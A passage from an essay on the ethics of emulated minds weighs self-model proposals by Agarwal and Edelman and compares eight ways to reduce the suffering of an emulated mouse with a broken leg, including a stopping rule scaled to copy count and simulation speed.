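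Agarwal and Edelman also borrow an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In one common design, an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" provides the reward. If the machine's self-model included the critic as well as the actor, the machine would understand why it felt bad and could see itself making progress. They concede that this would not help a machine with an unattainable goal. An emulated woman who is thirsty but has no mouth would have such a goal.

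Another suggestion is to switch the self-model off during routine work and restore it for difficult choices, especially life-threatening ones. This seems backwards for an emulated mouse, because its self-model would be off while it ate and slept and restored when something frightened it.

In *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), Edelman later questioned whether a system could keep the function of suffering without the experience. Another problem with the preferred solution is that a state that feels terrible may still be bad even if the system no longer regards it as its own. Newborn babies may have very little sense of self, but few people would conclude that they cannot suffer.

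### Eight options for one experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a broken leg impairs an emulated mouse's memory. They break a virtual leg, keep the mouse alone for a week and restrict its water so that it will search a maze for drops. Each day someone lifts it into the maze with a virtual glove. The mouse could suffer from pain, loneliness, thirst and fear of the glove.

| Option | What it could prevent | Cost | What remains uncertain |
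|---|---|---|---|
| Input removal | Pain from the fracture | Could remove the effect the researchers want to study | Whether pain develops without input, or itch gets worse |
| Affective dampening | Unpleasantness of the pain, perhaps some fear | Could alter attention and learning, and makes distress harder to detect | Which unpleasant states it relieves |
| Simulated drugs | Pain and, with an opioid, perhaps separation distress | Side effects and less valid results; a sedated mouse might be aware but unable to show it | Whether the software reproduces the drug's effects |
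| Better body and environment | Thirst, air hunger, nausea, some fear and boredom | Programming and computing; the maze needs a different reward | Whether every bodily signal is correct |
| Company | Loneliness | Computing for a second mouse, which could also suffer | Whether virtual touch is realistic enough |
| Monitoring with a stopping rule | Prolonged suffering of the kinds it detects | False alarms and unfinished experiments | Suffering that has no known marker |
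| Pausing | Further suffering while the program is stopped | Delay | How the mouse will feel when it resumes |
| Not running it | All of the emulation's suffering | Lost knowledge | Whether researchers will use a living mouse instead |

Thirst is the easiest of these harms to avoid, because the researchers could let the mouse drink freely and reward it with sugar water. They could also give it one of its sisters for company, and let it enter the maze through a door so that no glove has to come down from above. They can make these changes without knowing how a brain makes a state unpleasant. The changes also leave the mouse's brain unaltered, so the researchers can still rely on the usual signs of distress.

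The pain is a harder problem because it may be the reason a broken leg impairs memory. The researchers could start by removing the nociceptive input and comparing the injured mouse with an uninjured copy treated the same way. If the injured mouse still has a worse memory, something other than pain is at least partly responsible, and the researchers may not need to know more. If the two perform equally well, pain is a likely explanation, and the researchers must then decide whether confirming it justifies hurting a mouse.

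A stopping rule has to allow for the emulation's speed and the number of copies. If *n* copies run *s* times faster than real time and someone checks them every *T* hours, a problem could cause as much suffering as

n × s × T

mouse-hours before anyone notices. With 50 copies, a tenfold speed and hourly checks, that is 500 mouse-hours. An automatic check once every simulated minute would cut it to 50 mouse-minutes, provided the program stopped all the copies at once. The researchers should decide in advance which readings will end the experiment, because they will be tempted to continue when they are close to a result.

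Pausing an emulated mouse gives researchers time to think but does not relieve its distress. If they resume from the same state, the mouse will be exactly as thirsty and frightened as when they stopped. They should therefore correct the problem before resuming, or restore a copy saved before the distress began, though restoring it would not undo the suffering.

If the researchers cannot avoid severe suffering, they should not run the experiment. Sandberg's comparison with a living animal is a useful minimum standard if they apply it to more than pain. They could describe the experiment to an ethics committee as if it involved a living mouse that could not feel its broken leg. If the committee would refuse because the mouse would still experience fear, thirst and isolation, the researchers should not run the experiment on a faithful emulation either.
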